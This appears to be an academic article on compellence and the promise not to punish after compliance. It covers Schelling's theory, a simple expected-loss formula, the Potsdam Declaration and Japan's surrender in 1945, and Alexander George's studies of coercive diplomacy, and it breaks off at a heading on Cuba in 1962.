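# Compellence and the promise not to punish after compliance

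## Schelling's two kinds of threat and the promise inside them (1960–1966)

Compellence is the use of a threat, or of limited force with more to come, to make someone do something or give something up. Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from acting. A government practises deterrence when it warns a neighbour not to cross a border, and compellence when it threatens to bomb the neighbour unless it leaves a province it already holds. The terms come from the study of war and diplomacy, but the same logic applies to blackmail, strikes, debt collection and a fair part of raising children.

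The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence while the United States and the Soviet Union were working out how to live with each other's nuclear weapons. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote of "compellent" threats, with the adjective in quotation marks. He introduced the noun in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He did not much like it, but English had no counterpart to "deterrence" as it had "offense" for "defense". He thought "coercion" covered both kinds of threat, "intimidation" did not specify the behaviour sought, and "compulsion" had the adjective "compulsive", which means something else. The word survived, but for decades few scholars studied the subject. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, found 152 security articles in political science journals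 from 1960 to 2006 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

Both kinds of threat need a promise not to punish the victim for complying. Someone who says "hand it over or I shoot" must also convince the victim that "if you hand it over, I won't". Otherwise the victim has no reason to hand over anything. This promise, spoken or implied, is called coercive assurance. Schelling thought that a deterrent threat usually implies the promise, whereas a coercer who wants to compel has to make a deliberate effort to establish it.

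### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling separated coercion from brute force. Using brute force means taking what one wants without needing anyone's consent. An army that seizes a valley has to consider the defenders' strength but can ignore their wishes. Coercion means threatening harm to get someone to choose what one wants, so the coercer has to consider what the target wants and fears. Deterrence and compellence are both forms of coercion.

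The target's wishes matter because brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but then he has to carry him. If he uses what wrestlers and police call a "come-along" hold, which hurts when the man resists and eases when he walks, the man will walk to jail. The easing matters as much as the pain, because a hold that hurt equally either way would give him no reason to walk.

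Schelling takes his military example from Herodotus. The Persians wanted certain Ionian cities to desert their allies, and they told their ambassadors to begin by promising not to burn houses or temples or treat the cities more harshly than before the trouble started. The ambassadors were to wait until a city refused before warning that defeat would bring slavery, castration of the boys, deportation of the girls and confiscation of the land.

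In Schelling's account, killing Comanches to clear them off the land was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors behave was coercion. The same act can be either, depending on whether the survivors have anything to gain by behaving. For the same reason, coercion requires that the two parties' interests not be wholly opposed. If the target's pain were the coercer's greatest delight, the coercer would simply inflict it, and any promise to stop would be worthless.

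Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers, reports that officers dislike the idea that coercion depends on the enemy's cooperation, however unwilling. She also found a draft of American joint doctrine that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. The difference matters because a state that takes by force owes the loser no assurance. An officer trained on the draft would therefore have missed half of what a compellent threat must contain, the promise not to punish after compliance. Academic usage also varies. Some scholars say "coercion" when they mean compellence alone, and many call the peacetime use of compellence "coercive diplomacy".

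Here, a threat or promise is credible if the party it is addressed to believes it. A kidnapper who intends to kill his hostage may still make a credible promise of release, and one who intends to keep his promise may not be believed.

### How the two threats differ

Schelling explained the difference between deterrent and compellent threats with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, and the oncoming driver must then decide whether to collide. If the oncoming driver wants the parked car to move, saying "move or I'll ram you" achieves little, because he can still choose not to ram and the parked driver can wait to see whether he means it. He has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, so that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Even then, if a car takes longer to start than to stop, the parked driver may not get clear in time.

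Deterrence leaves the next move to the target, while compellence requires the coercer to move. Often a coercer can commit itself to an action only by beginning it, so it tends to inflict the punishment *until* the target acts, whereas a deterrer would inflict it *if* the target acts. A compeller therefore has to start something that it can itself bear for as long as the target holds out. A deterrer can threaten a catastrophe far out of proportion to what it is protecting, because a threat that works is never carried out. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden, and the mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can tell them nothing and the captive knows it.

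In 1960, Schelling suggested that a coercer create a risk of disaster where starting the disaster itself would be absurd. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive. The coercer may be able to tolerate a one per cent chance of calamity for each week of refusal. From this, Schelling concluded that too large a threat is merely superfluous in deterrence but can defeat its own purpose in compellence, because a compellent threat begins to take effect as soon as the coercer makes it.

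Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in timing. "If you cross this line we shoot" applies whenever the target crosses, preferably never. A demand to move must come due at some point, or it is only a posture. The target needs enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Schelling insisted on a deadline, but Sechser later pointed out that real compellent threats rarely carry an explicit one, because leaders like to keep their options open. He would rather test whether deadlines help than make them part of the definition, though he grants that a deadline is sometimes implied. His objection therefore weakens the definition more than the reasoning behind it, which requires only that the target expect to be worse off if it waits.

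Compellent demands are often less clear than deterrent ones. "Stop where you are" is clear, while "go back" leaves open how far. A deterrer's preparations often show what is forbidden, and it was clear what the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. Schelling remarked in *The Art of Commitment* that if the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make the Soviet side give way, nothing would have shown where they meant to stop. A Western move to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian rising of 1956 might have grown into a demand for all of Hungary, and perhaps for more after that. Sometimes the coercer does not know its own demand in detail. Schelling suggested that when the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it may have wanted a weaker insurgency in the South without knowing which acts by Hanoi would bring that about, though he added that the public record did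 not settle the matter.

Compliance with a compellent threat is also more visible than compliance with a deterrent one. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from taking Quemoy, a small island held by its Nationalist rivals, and it kept announcing that it would do so when it chose. A target that gives something up does so in full view. Schelling imagined the American naval base at Guantánamo, in Cuba, losing its water supply. If an earthquake had cut off the water, the Americans might have found the base uneconomic and left without embarrassment. Leaving because Fidel Castro had turned off the water would have been submission. A compellent threat can thus make the act it demands more humiliating, so Schelling saw some merit in vague or private demands, which a target can meet without seeming to. But demands also need to be clear, and he offered no rule for balancing the two.

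Finally, compellence has to end, whereas successful deterrence continues. A coercer that has started a bombing campaign or a blockade must be able to stop when the target complies, or the target has no reason to comply. The campaign makes stopping harder, because it disturbs the situation and tempts the coercer to change its aims partway through. If the coercer wants something that takes time, such as sustained good behaviour or tribute over several years, it needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to start again. Lord Portal's account of how British aircraft policed the Empire describes bombed villages that had to hand over a fine and human hostages. These devices protect the coercer, but a target that has complied must rely on the coercer's word.

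Schelling recognized that these contrasts are matters of degree. Making an opponent stop something it is already doing, such as flying over one's territory or holding prisoners, is much like compellence, even though the demand is to refrain. A blockade falls between deterrence and compellence because the navy must first sail into position, but can then wait and leave the other side to decide whether to collide.

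### The second mile

"Any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances," Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*. His example was a man who says "One more step and I shoot," which works as a threat only if the other man believes that stopping will save him. In deterrence this belief is easy to establish because the deterrer is already keeping its promise. Each minute that the intruder stands still and the gunman does not fire is evidence that standing still is safe.

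Suppose the gunman now says "move back a mile and I won't shoot". The other man must move back before he can find out whether the gunman will keep his word. He needs two promises, that the gunman will not shoot and that the gunman will not later demand another mile. The gunman's present conduct can't show whether he will keep either promise, because the situation in which he would keep or break it has not arisen. The only advance evidence Schelling could think of was a long record of keeping one's assurances.

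Even if a deterrer does nothing, its threat can stop restraining the other side. If that side comes to expect an attack whatever it does, it has a reason to strike first, and quickly. Schelling made this point in 1960 about the American policy of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear strike. He argued that too impressive a capacity for surprise attack might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

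Smaller cases have the same structure. Libraries that want overdue books returned and tax offices that want back taxes paid offer an amnesty along with the threat. Schelling admitted that he sometimes used a vague threat of his anger to keep his children in order, and that it stopped working when one of them told another that "Daddy's mad already".

Schelling thought the promise not to punish after compliance had been neglected because the West dealt mostly in deterrence, where the promise needs no separate attention. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) give a similar explanation fifty-five years later in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They argue that implied assurances seemed entirely believable during the Cold War, so scholars concentrated on what makes threats believable. They add that after the Soviet collapse, the United States turned from deterring a rival to demanding changes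 from much weaker states, and its adversaries could no longer take its restraint for granted.

The earlier book treats promises more technically. Schelling argued that a bargain needs a promise whenever one party has the last move and would gain by cheating. A company therefore benefits from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. A kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who is willing to swear never to identify him, have no court to enforce the oath and may find no other way to make it binding. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could incriminate the other.

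Schelling also imagined twenty men held up by one man with a gun and six bullets. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six men. They can make him surrender without losing anyone if they can commit themselves both to rushing him if he refuses and to sparing his life if he gives up. Although they are far stronger, the gunman can defeat their threat by showing that he could not believe their promise.

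A small game in the same book, played by a coercer and a target, shows what the promise is worth. If the target defies the coercer and goes unpunished, the target gets 5 and the coercer gets 2. If it defies and is punished, each gets 1. If it complies and goes unpunished, each gets 4. If it complies and is punished anyway, the target gets 0 and the coercer gets 5. The coercer would therefore rather not carry out its threat after defiance or keep its promise after compliance.

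If the coercer can bind itself only to the threat, the target expects to be punished even after complying, because punishing would give the coercer 5. The target compares 1 for defying with 0 for complying, and defies. The coercer foresees this, so it makes no threat and settles for 2. If the coercer can also bind itself to the promise, the target compares 1 with 4 and complies, and the coercer gets 4. The coercer gives up one unit by keeping its promise but ends up two units better off than if it could not make one. The target gets 4 instead of the 5 it would have had if the coercer could promise nothing. Schelling noticed that a target able to refuse the promise in advance, and be seen refusing it, would therefore escape the threat as well.

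Schelling proposed ways to make promises credible when no court will enforce them. Two parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their promises, and those who do not can sometimes create one by dividing a single bargain into many small instalments, so that neither risks much at any step. Instalments suit two donors who each want the other to pay a share, but they work less well between a coercer and a target, because a target worried that compliance will bring further demands expects to see just such a series of modest ones.

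### The target's choice as a sum

Cebul and colleagues reduce the target's problem to two questions: how likely is punishment if I resist, and how likely is the coercer to show restraint if I give in? A simple formula puts the two together. It is a reconstruction, not Schelling's own notation, and it assumes a target that weighs each possible loss by its probability. Let *d* be the chance of punishment if the target defies, *k* the chance of punishment if it complies, *L* the loss from punishment, and *C* the loss from complying. Defiance then costs *d* × *L* on average, and compliance costs *C* plus *k* × *L*. Compliance is the cheaper course when

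**(d − k) × L > C**

The threat affects *d*, the promise affects *k*, and the target's choice depends on the difference between them. Suppose the target would lose 100 if punished and 30 by complying, and puts the chance of punishment at 90 per cent if it refuses.

| Situation | d | k | L | C | (d − k) × L | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise fully believed | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 90 | complies |
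| Promise mostly doubted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 20 | defies |
| Threat now certain, promise doubted a little more | 1.0 | 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 20 | defies |
| Much harsher punishment, promise still doubted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 300 | 30 | 60 | complies |

The target in the second row hardly doubts the threat, but it refuses because complying would spare it too little. The coercer in the third row gained nothing by making its threat completely certain, because *k* rose by as much as *d*.

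As the last row shows, a target that thinks punishment will probably come anyway may still comply, if the punishment is terrible enough and compliance reduces its likelihood enough. The common claim that coercion works only with assurances is therefore too strong, read strictly. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat of massive destruction may deter "only if" an implicit promise of nondestruction goes with it. Cebul and colleagues likewise hold that a coercive attempt must include credible assurances to succeed, though elsewhere they say more cautiously that an attempt without them is less likely to work. With the numbers in the first row, the target complies as long as *k* is below 0.6. If the punishment is tripled, that limit rises to 0.8. In Schelling's own game, where *L* is 4 and *C* is 1, a target certain of punishment for defiance would comply as long as it put the chance of betrayal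 below three in four.

When *k* equals *d*, a harsher threat has no effect, because the gap is zero and zero times any loss is still zero. This is Schelling's case of the gunman who means to shoot whatever happens, and "only" is exactly right for that case. If *k* exceeds *d*, because compliance would leave the target more exposed than resistance would, a harsher threat makes defiance more attractive.

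The fourth row also assumes that a coercer can triple the punishment without changing *k*. That is doubtful, because measures that strengthen a threat can weaken the promise, a problem the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

The second mile, meaning further demands after compliance, has to be counted separately. Suppose the coercer never punishes compliance, so that *k* is 0, but the target expects three more demands, each imposing the same loss as the present one. The target would lose 120 over time by giving in, compared with an expected loss of 90 from refusing once. It should therefore refuse the first demand, even though the coercer would keep its promise not to punish. Fear of punishment after compliance and fear of further demands often occur together, but a coercer may have to address them by different means.

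### Why scholars think compellence is harder

Most writers on the subject believe that compelling is harder than deterring. Among the four reasons Sechser collects, Schelling's is that the coercer must move first, which makes the threat less believable and so lowers *d* in the formula. Barry Posen argued in 1996 that yielding to a compellent threat invites further predation, which is the worry about the second mile, while yielding to a deterrent threat does not. Robert Art held that compellence humiliates the target as well as hurting it, and so rouses its passions, which adds to *C*.

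The remaining reason is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and handing over something they hold is a loss in a way that forgoing something they never had is not. If the target in the table felt the cost of complying twice as heavily, at 60 instead of 30, it would still give in to a coercer it fully trusted. But the chance of betrayal it could tolerate would fall from just under 0.6 to just under 0.3, so it would need a more credible promise.

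Only Posen's reason is directly about assurance, so a coercer that had always kept its promises would still face the other three. None of the four reasons is a measurement. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent. That is low, but there is no comparable figure for deterrence because, as Schelling explained, when a deterrent threat works nothing happens, and no one can be sure the threat was the reason.

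### Whose status quo?

The distinction between deterrence and compellence depends on what counts as the status quo, and the parties to a dispute often disagree about that. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein raised this objection in 1989 against a well-known set of deterrence cases assembled by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. Washington regarded its threats against China in the 1950s as a defence of Taiwan, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to force China to accept the division of its own country. When the United States protected Panama's revolt against Colombia in 1903, it told Colombia to hold back, which sounds like deterrence, but holding back meant losing Panama. On this view, the same threat can be deterrent to the party that makes it and compellent to the party that receives it.

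To decide which threats to include in his dataset, Sechser asks whether a threat demands a change in the situation on the ground. If it does, it is compellent, and if it aims to preserve that situation, it is deterrent. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet, which the Greeks call Imia and the Turks Kardak, and warning each other to drop their claims. Sechser leaves these incidents out because each warning followed a seizure and the other side could comply by doing nothing. Under this rule, a state that grabs an island and then warns off the previous owner counts as a deterrer. Sechser accepts this and says the rule implies no judgement about rightful ownership.

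The material test is the right one for the question of assurance. A deterrer's promise is easy to believe because the target can watch the coercer keep it, and that depends on the material facts. However Beijing felt about Taiwan, it could observe year after year that the United States did not attack while China held off. But humiliation and the dread of loss depend on what the target believes to be its own, and here Lebow and Stein have the better argument. A government told to stay out of territory it regards as stolen may feel that it is being made to give something up, and it may resist as stubbornly as if it were.

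## Case studies of ultimatums: Japan in 1945, Cuba in 1962 and George's conditions

Schelling took examples from wherever he found them to illustrate an argument, while other scholars of the same decades reconstructed particular ultimatums from diplomatic records and asked why the target had given in or refused. Two of these crises bear most directly on the promise not to punish after compliance, because the demands differed so much in size. In 1945 the Allies demanded that Japan disarm and submit to occupation. In 1962 the United States demanded little more than that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba.

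### What a beaten country can still sell

In *Strategic Surrender*, Paul Kecskemeti (1958) studied the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War and asked what they implied for a thermonuclear war. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American air force. He focused on governments that stop fighting before they have to. A country that has certainly lost may still have troops, ships and territory that the winner would have to lose lives to destroy or take. Kecskemeti treated surrender as a bargain in which the loser gives up its ability to inflict these further losses, and in return the winner spares it the last round of destruction and perhaps grants something more.

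In June 1940 France could have continued the war from North Africa with its fleet. Hitler let it keep a government and an unoccupied zone in the south and promised not to use French warships, and France stopped fighting. Germany fought on in 1945 until it had almost nothing left to bargain with.

A losing state can get worse terms with every battle it loses, which is a reason to surrender early. But if it thinks it can still win one battle, it may hold out for better terms. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes a disagreement over this in Tokyo in 1945. The foreign minister, Tōgō Shigenori, wanted to negotiate before the Allies invaded the home islands. The army thought it had to deal the invaders one heavy blow first. Both aimed to preserve the "national polity", the political order with the emperor at its head.

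The loser must also hand over its weapons at once, while the winner keeps its side of the bargain over the following years, by leaving the population unharmed and eventually withdrawing. By then the loser cannot resume the war if the winner cheats. This is capitulation, which means complying with a demand so large that the target gives up the means to resist later ones. Schelling's man, by contrast, can still refuse to walk a second mile after he has walked back the first.

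*Concluding a War*, a review of Kecskemeti's book, described Japan in July 1945 as a "textbook case for strategic surrender", given that the atomic bombs existed. Japan had lost most of its navy, American bombers were burning its cities and it was running out of fuel. It still had millions of soldiers at home and across Asia who would probably fight if ordered to.

### The Potsdam Declaration

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China issued the *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (U.S. State Department, 1945), which called on Japan to surrender. They warned that using their full power would devastate the Japanese homeland, and they pointed to Germany as an example. They said the alternative to surrender was "prompt and utter destruction". They mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the possibility that the Soviet Union would join the war, and they set no date, though they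 said they would "brook no delay".

The Potsdam Declaration made enormous demands of Japan, which would lose its empire, accept occupation, pay reparations and see its war criminals tried. The Allies would remove "for all time" the authority of those who had misled the people into a war of conquest. But about half of the declaration consists of promises. Disarmed soldiers could go home. The Allies did not intend to enslave the Japanese or destroy the nation. Japan could keep its peaceful industries, buy raw materials and in time return to world trade. The occupying forces would leave once they had achieved their aims and the Japanese people had freely established a peaceful and responsible government.

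Several of these promises were meant to reassure Japan that surrender would not lead to further demands. The Allies listed their terms and said they would not deviate from them. But the Allies alone would judge whether they had achieved their aims, and therefore when the occupation would end. The declaration also offered more to ordinary Japanese, who had no say in the decision, than to the ministers and generals who would make it, some of whom could expect to lose their posts and stand trial.

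The Potsdam Declaration offered nothing on the emperor, and the omission was deliberate. The U.S. State Department's *Draft Proclamation by the Heads of State* (1945), from early July, had a paragraph on ending the occupation that allowed for "a constitutional monarchy under the present dynasty" if the peace-loving nations believed in such a government's peaceful intentions. The secretaries of war and the navy and the acting secretary of state had all approved this draft.

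Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, objected to the promise in comments that Grew (1945) telegraphed to the American delegation in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State*. Hull granted that the promise might shorten the war and save Allied lives, but said nobody knew how it would work out. He warned that the militarists would try to obstruct it, and that if it failed it would encourage the Japanese and cause "terrible political repercussions" at home. He asked whether it would be better to wait for the climax of the bombing and Russia's entry into the war. His objection is a serious challenge to the view that more assurance is always better, because a promise made too early can look like fatigue and weaken the threat.

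The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had a different complaint, fearing that some Japanese would read the sentence as a plan to depose Hirohito and enthrone a relative, while radicals would read it as a commitment to keep the monarchy. The Chiefs proposed saying only that the Japanese would choose their own form of government, and the final text adopted the substance of this proposal.

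Domestic politics also made it harder to soften the surrender terms. Franklin Roosevelt had made unconditional surrender his policy, and the History News Network's *Unconditional Surrender* (2020) describes how conservatives who had fought his New Deal pressed to modify it after his death. Any softening therefore looked like a victory for his conservative opponents.

Stimson (1945), in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, accepted the Joint Chiefs' wording but also tried to make submission easier. The draft said that the Allies would fight until Japan's "unconditional capitulation". His dictionary defined a capitulation as a conditional surrender, so the phrase contradicted itself, and he thought a poor translation might make it worse. He also saw no need to repeat the idea of unconditional surrender when that would make it harder for the Japanese to give up publicly. He suggested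 "until she ceases to resist", and those words went into the declaration.

Stimson's diary for 24 July shows that he still thought a reassurance about the dynasty might "make or mar" Japan's acceptance. By then the text had gone to Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, and it was too late to change it. Stimson asked President Truman to be ready to reassure the Japanese orally, through diplomatic channels, if they hesitated on that one point. Truman said he had this in mind.

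In the declaration's closing paragraph, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender "of all the Japanese armed forces", which is narrower than the surrender of a state. The Truman Library Institute (2025) therefore describes the declaration as a way to avoid unconditional surrender that Japan's leaders tragically ignored. Tōgō noticed the difference and advised his colleagues not to reject the offer while Japan waited for an answer from Moscow, which it had asked to mediate. But Prime Minister Suzuki Kantarō told the press that the government would ignore it. His word, *mokusatsu*, means roughly to kill with silence. According to the U.S. State Department's *Issuance of a proclamation calling for the surrender of Japan*, Stimson seems to have read a translation containing the phrase "unworthy of public notice". Truman took Suzuki's statement as a refusal.

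### The condition and the answer

An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Two days later the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, said that Japan's request for mediation had lost its basis, and endorsed the Potsdam terms. Soviet troops attacked in Manchuria on 9 August, and the same day a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki.

Japan's six most senior leaders met that morning and split evenly. Three would accept the Potsdam terms if the Allies left the emperor's position alone. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and keep the occupation small or avoid it altogether. These conditions would have left Japan some means of holding the Allies to their word, so it would not have had to rely on a promise alone. In the early hours of 10 August the emperor chose to ask only that his position be left alone.

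Switzerland passed the message to Washington. According to Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that it contained no demand that "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a sovereign ruler". This condition went well beyond the constitutional monarchy in the July draft. Under the existing constitution the emperor commanded the army and navy and approved every law, so accepting the condition literally might have let him veto the reforms the Allies were fighting to impose.

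Truman's advisers were divided. Stimson wanted to agree, because only the emperor could make the armies scattered across Asia lay down their weapons, and without him the Americans might have to fight for one island after another. That power is what Kecskemeti meant by a loser with something to sell. Secretary of State James Byrnes did not want to be seen yielding.

The answer that Byrnes (1945) sent through the Swiss on 11 August neither accepted nor rejected the condition. From the moment of surrender, the authority of the emperor and the government would be "subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied powers". The emperor would have to authorise the surrender and order his forces to stop fighting, and the Japanese people would freely decide the ultimate form of government. Because the emperor would still be giving orders, though under a supreme commander, officials in Tokyo could read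 the answer as an assurance that he would remain emperor, while officials in Washington could read it as requiring unconditional surrender. Matthews (1945) records in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* that he rang the Swiss chargé d'affaires the same morning to say that the American government expected a prompt reply.

The Japanese foreign ministry translated "subject to" as a softer phrase, closer to "under the restrictions of". The army was not deceived, and the argument in Tokyo continued until the emperor decided the matter again on 14 August. Japan referred to both the American answer and the declaration in its acceptance, which is reproduced in Legal Tools (1945), an archive for international criminal law. That night a group of officers occupied the palace grounds but failed to stop the broadcast of the emperor's announcement.

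The United States kept the implied promise. General Douglas MacArthur, the supreme commander, warned Washington in January 1946 that if the Allies put Hirohito on trial, he might need a million soldiers to hold the country. Japan had handed over its weapons, but the Americans still needed its obedience, which gave them a reason to keep their word. The constitution of 1947 left the emperor as a symbol of the state without power, and the occupation ended in 1952. The Soviet Union had endorsed the terms but broke the promise that disarmed soldiers could go home. The soldiers it held had no leverage left, and it sent some 600,000 Japanese to labour camps, where tens of thousands died. The last survivors returned in 1956.

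### What moved Tokyo

Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered. Sadao Asada, in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), and Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), give the greatest weight to the bombs. Hirohito told Tōgō on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war must end. In his surrender broadcast, he mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb" but did not mention the Soviet attack. The bombs also gave the peace party an excuse for surrender, since generals could blame the defeat on science rather than on the army.

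Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), argues that the Soviet entry mattered more than the atomic bombs. Until 9 August the diplomats had hoped that Moscow would mediate, and the army had hoped that it would stay neutral while Japan fought the Americans. The six leaders had not met as a body to discuss Hiroshima, but they met within hours of the invasion of Manchuria. A Soviet occupation would also have threatened the throne more than an American one. In his separate message to the troops on 17 August, the emperor gave the Soviet entry as a reason for surrendering and did not mention the bombs. Frank replies that the army's leaders still wanted to fight after they learned of the Soviet attack.

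Robert Pape argues in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that civilian suffering had little effect on the decision to surrender. In his account, Japan's leaders gave up when they saw that they could no longer defend the home islands, and the blockade and the Soviet advance did more than the bombing to convince them.

Gar Alperovitz, in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1995), is among those who think that an earlier promise about the emperor, together with Soviet entry, would probably have ended the war without the bombs. There is strong evidence that the emperor's position mattered. Hirohito recalled in 1946 that on 12 August an uncle had asked him whether the war would go on if Japan could not preserve the national polity, and that he had replied "of course". He was defending his conduct when he gave that account, but the single condition in the note of 10 August supports it. It is less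 clear that the promise would have sufficed in July. Frank cites telegrams intercepted by the Americans, in which Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Satō Naotake, recommended surrender on 18 July on almost any terms that spared the imperial house. Tōgō answered on 21 July that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender under any circumstances. He was replying to a subordinate and had no Allied offer to consider, so the exchange is good evidence of the cabinet's mood but weaker evidence of the effect a firm offer would have had.

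In the previous section's formula, the bombs and the Soviet attack raised *d*, the probability of punishment for defiance, and *L*, the loss that punishment would bring. The answer of 11 August reduced what the Japanese leaders expected to lose if they gave in. These changes all came within eight days, so we cannot tell from the records how much each contributed. The most defensible reading is that the two shocks brought the emperor close to surrendering, but he needed some assurance about the throne to go through with it. If so, giving the assurance earlier might have helped the Allies, but it probably would not have brought peace in July.

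### George's coercive diplomacy

The Allies made their demand at the end of a total war. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, studied what a government could achieve with threats before resorting to total war. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons (1971) compared three American crises, in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. They wrote partly to correct a lesson some officials had drawn from Cuba, that a president who showed enough resolve would make any weaker opponent back down. They suspected that this belief had contributed to the decision to bomb North Vietnam in 1965. George returned to the subject in a short book, *Forceful Persuasion* (George 1992), and then in a second edition of the earlier work, in which George, Simons and their contributors examined seven cases.

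George defined coercive diplomacy as an effort to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action by threatening punishment if it refuses. A government may use force, but only "exemplary" force, just enough to show that it is willing to do more. He disliked the word "compellence" for two reasons. It did not distinguish a defender's demand that an aggressor withdraw from a robber's demand for a victim's wallet, and George called the second kind of demand blackmail. It also suggested that threats alone produce compliance, whereas he wanted room for persuasion and compromise. Excluding blackmail requires knowing who disturbed the status quo, and Lebow and Stein raised difficulties with determining that.

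The strategy takes four forms, which apply different amounts of pressure. With "try and see", the coercer makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits to see if it works before deciding on another. With the "gradual turning of the screw", it warns from the start that it will increase the pressure in stages. A tacit ultimatum conveys urgency and a strong threat through actions such as troop movements. A full ultimatum contains an explicit demand, a time limit and a specific threat.

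Ultimatums carry the greatest risks. The opponent may think the threat is a bluff or find compliance too humiliating, and either way the coercer must then act or back down. The opponent may also comply in part and so weaken the pressure, or believe the threat completely and attack first. George and Simons's example is Japan in 1941. The United States demanded that Japan leave China, and in July it cut off the oil on which the Japanese armed forces depended. Tokyo fully believed the threat but had no tolerable way to comply. It saw a choice between slow defeat and a war it would probably lose, and it attacked Pearl Harbor.

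George also graded demands by size, from mildest to most ambitious: that the opponent stop short of its goal (Type A), undo what it has done (Type B), or change its government (Type C). The more ambitious the demand, the harder the opponent will resist. A demand for a change of regime also undermines the promise not to punish, in a way George did not spell out. The leaders who must decide whether to comply will lose power if they do, and hardly any assurance about the country's future can make up for that. At Potsdam the Allies demanded something close to a change of regime, which may be why the one assurance that mattered in Tokyo concerned the emperor.

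The table below shows how George and Simons judged the outcomes of their seven cases, alongside their judgement about inducements, which comes from their conclusions.

| Case | What the United States demanded | Inducements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | withdraw from China | modest | failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | stop an advance | substantial | success |
| Cuba, 1962 | remove missiles | substantial | success |
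| North Vietnam, 1965 | stop supporting the war in the South | economic aid, which Hanoi probably saw as a bribe | failure |
| Libya, 1986 | stop supporting terrorism | little or none | ambiguous |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | change the government | little or none | ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | withdraw from Kuwait | little or none | failure |

The two clear successes were the only cases with large inducements. But both also involved limited demands on a Soviet leadership that feared a wider war, so these cases can't show how much the inducements mattered.

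### Where the promise sits among the conditions

George and Simons listed eight conditions that favour success. The coercer should have a clear objective, strong motivation, firm leadership and enough support at home and abroad. The opponent should believe that the coercer cares more about the issue than it does, that compliance is urgent and that refusal will lead to an escalation it can't accept. The terms of settlement should be clear. They adapted the list from the first edition, dropping the need for usable military options because economic pressure sometimes works.

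In George's basic model, coercive diplomacy succeeds when a credible and potent threat backs the demand. The model leaves out what the opponent expects if it complies. George brings in the promise later, when he discusses inducements and says that reassurances must be as credible as threats. It also appears in his last condition, which concerns the terms of the settlement. George and Simons explain that an opponent may want precise terms because it fears that the coercer reads the settlement more broadly than it has let on, or will renew the pressure after winning the first concession. Schelling's second mile describes the same fear. The opponent may therefore need "specific and reliable assurances" that the coercer will carry out its side.

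Diplomats often offer inducements and coercive assurances together, but the two have different effects. An inducement, such as aid, a concession elsewhere or help in saving face, lowers *C*, the loss from complying. An assurance gives the target nothing new, but it lowers *k*, the chance of punishment after compliance. Generous inducements can still fail if the target expects to be attacked even if it complies.

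Laos illustrates the condition. The Kennedy administration wanted the communist forces, which were winning, to accept a ceasefire and a neutral government. It agreed beforehand to some of the arrangements for neutrality. It also promised the Soviet Union to withdraw the American military mission and send all aid through an international body if the communist governments did the same. Soviet leaders therefore knew in advance what the Americans would do and what they expected in return.

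In the Gulf crisis, Saddam Hussein refused the ultimatum to withdraw from Kuwait by 15 January 1991. As the deadline approached, the Bush administration feared that he would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal, which might have split the coalition and left him with some of his gains. Journalists reported that officials called this the "nightmare scenario". A government that fears partial compliance is badly placed to convince its opponent that complying will be safe. George and Simons do not draw this conclusion. They suggest that Saddam refused partly because he found the ultimatum humiliating, and they admit that nobody had good evidence of his thinking.

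George and his colleagues considered four conditions especially important: the opponent's belief that the coercer cares more, a sense of urgency, fear of escalation and clear terms of settlement. Only Laos and Cuba met all four. Yet when the writers reduced their advice to three beliefs that a coercer must create in the opponent's mind, they kept the first three conditions and left out the terms of settlement. They omitted assurance even though their work said more about it than any other in this period.

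### Cuba, October 1962

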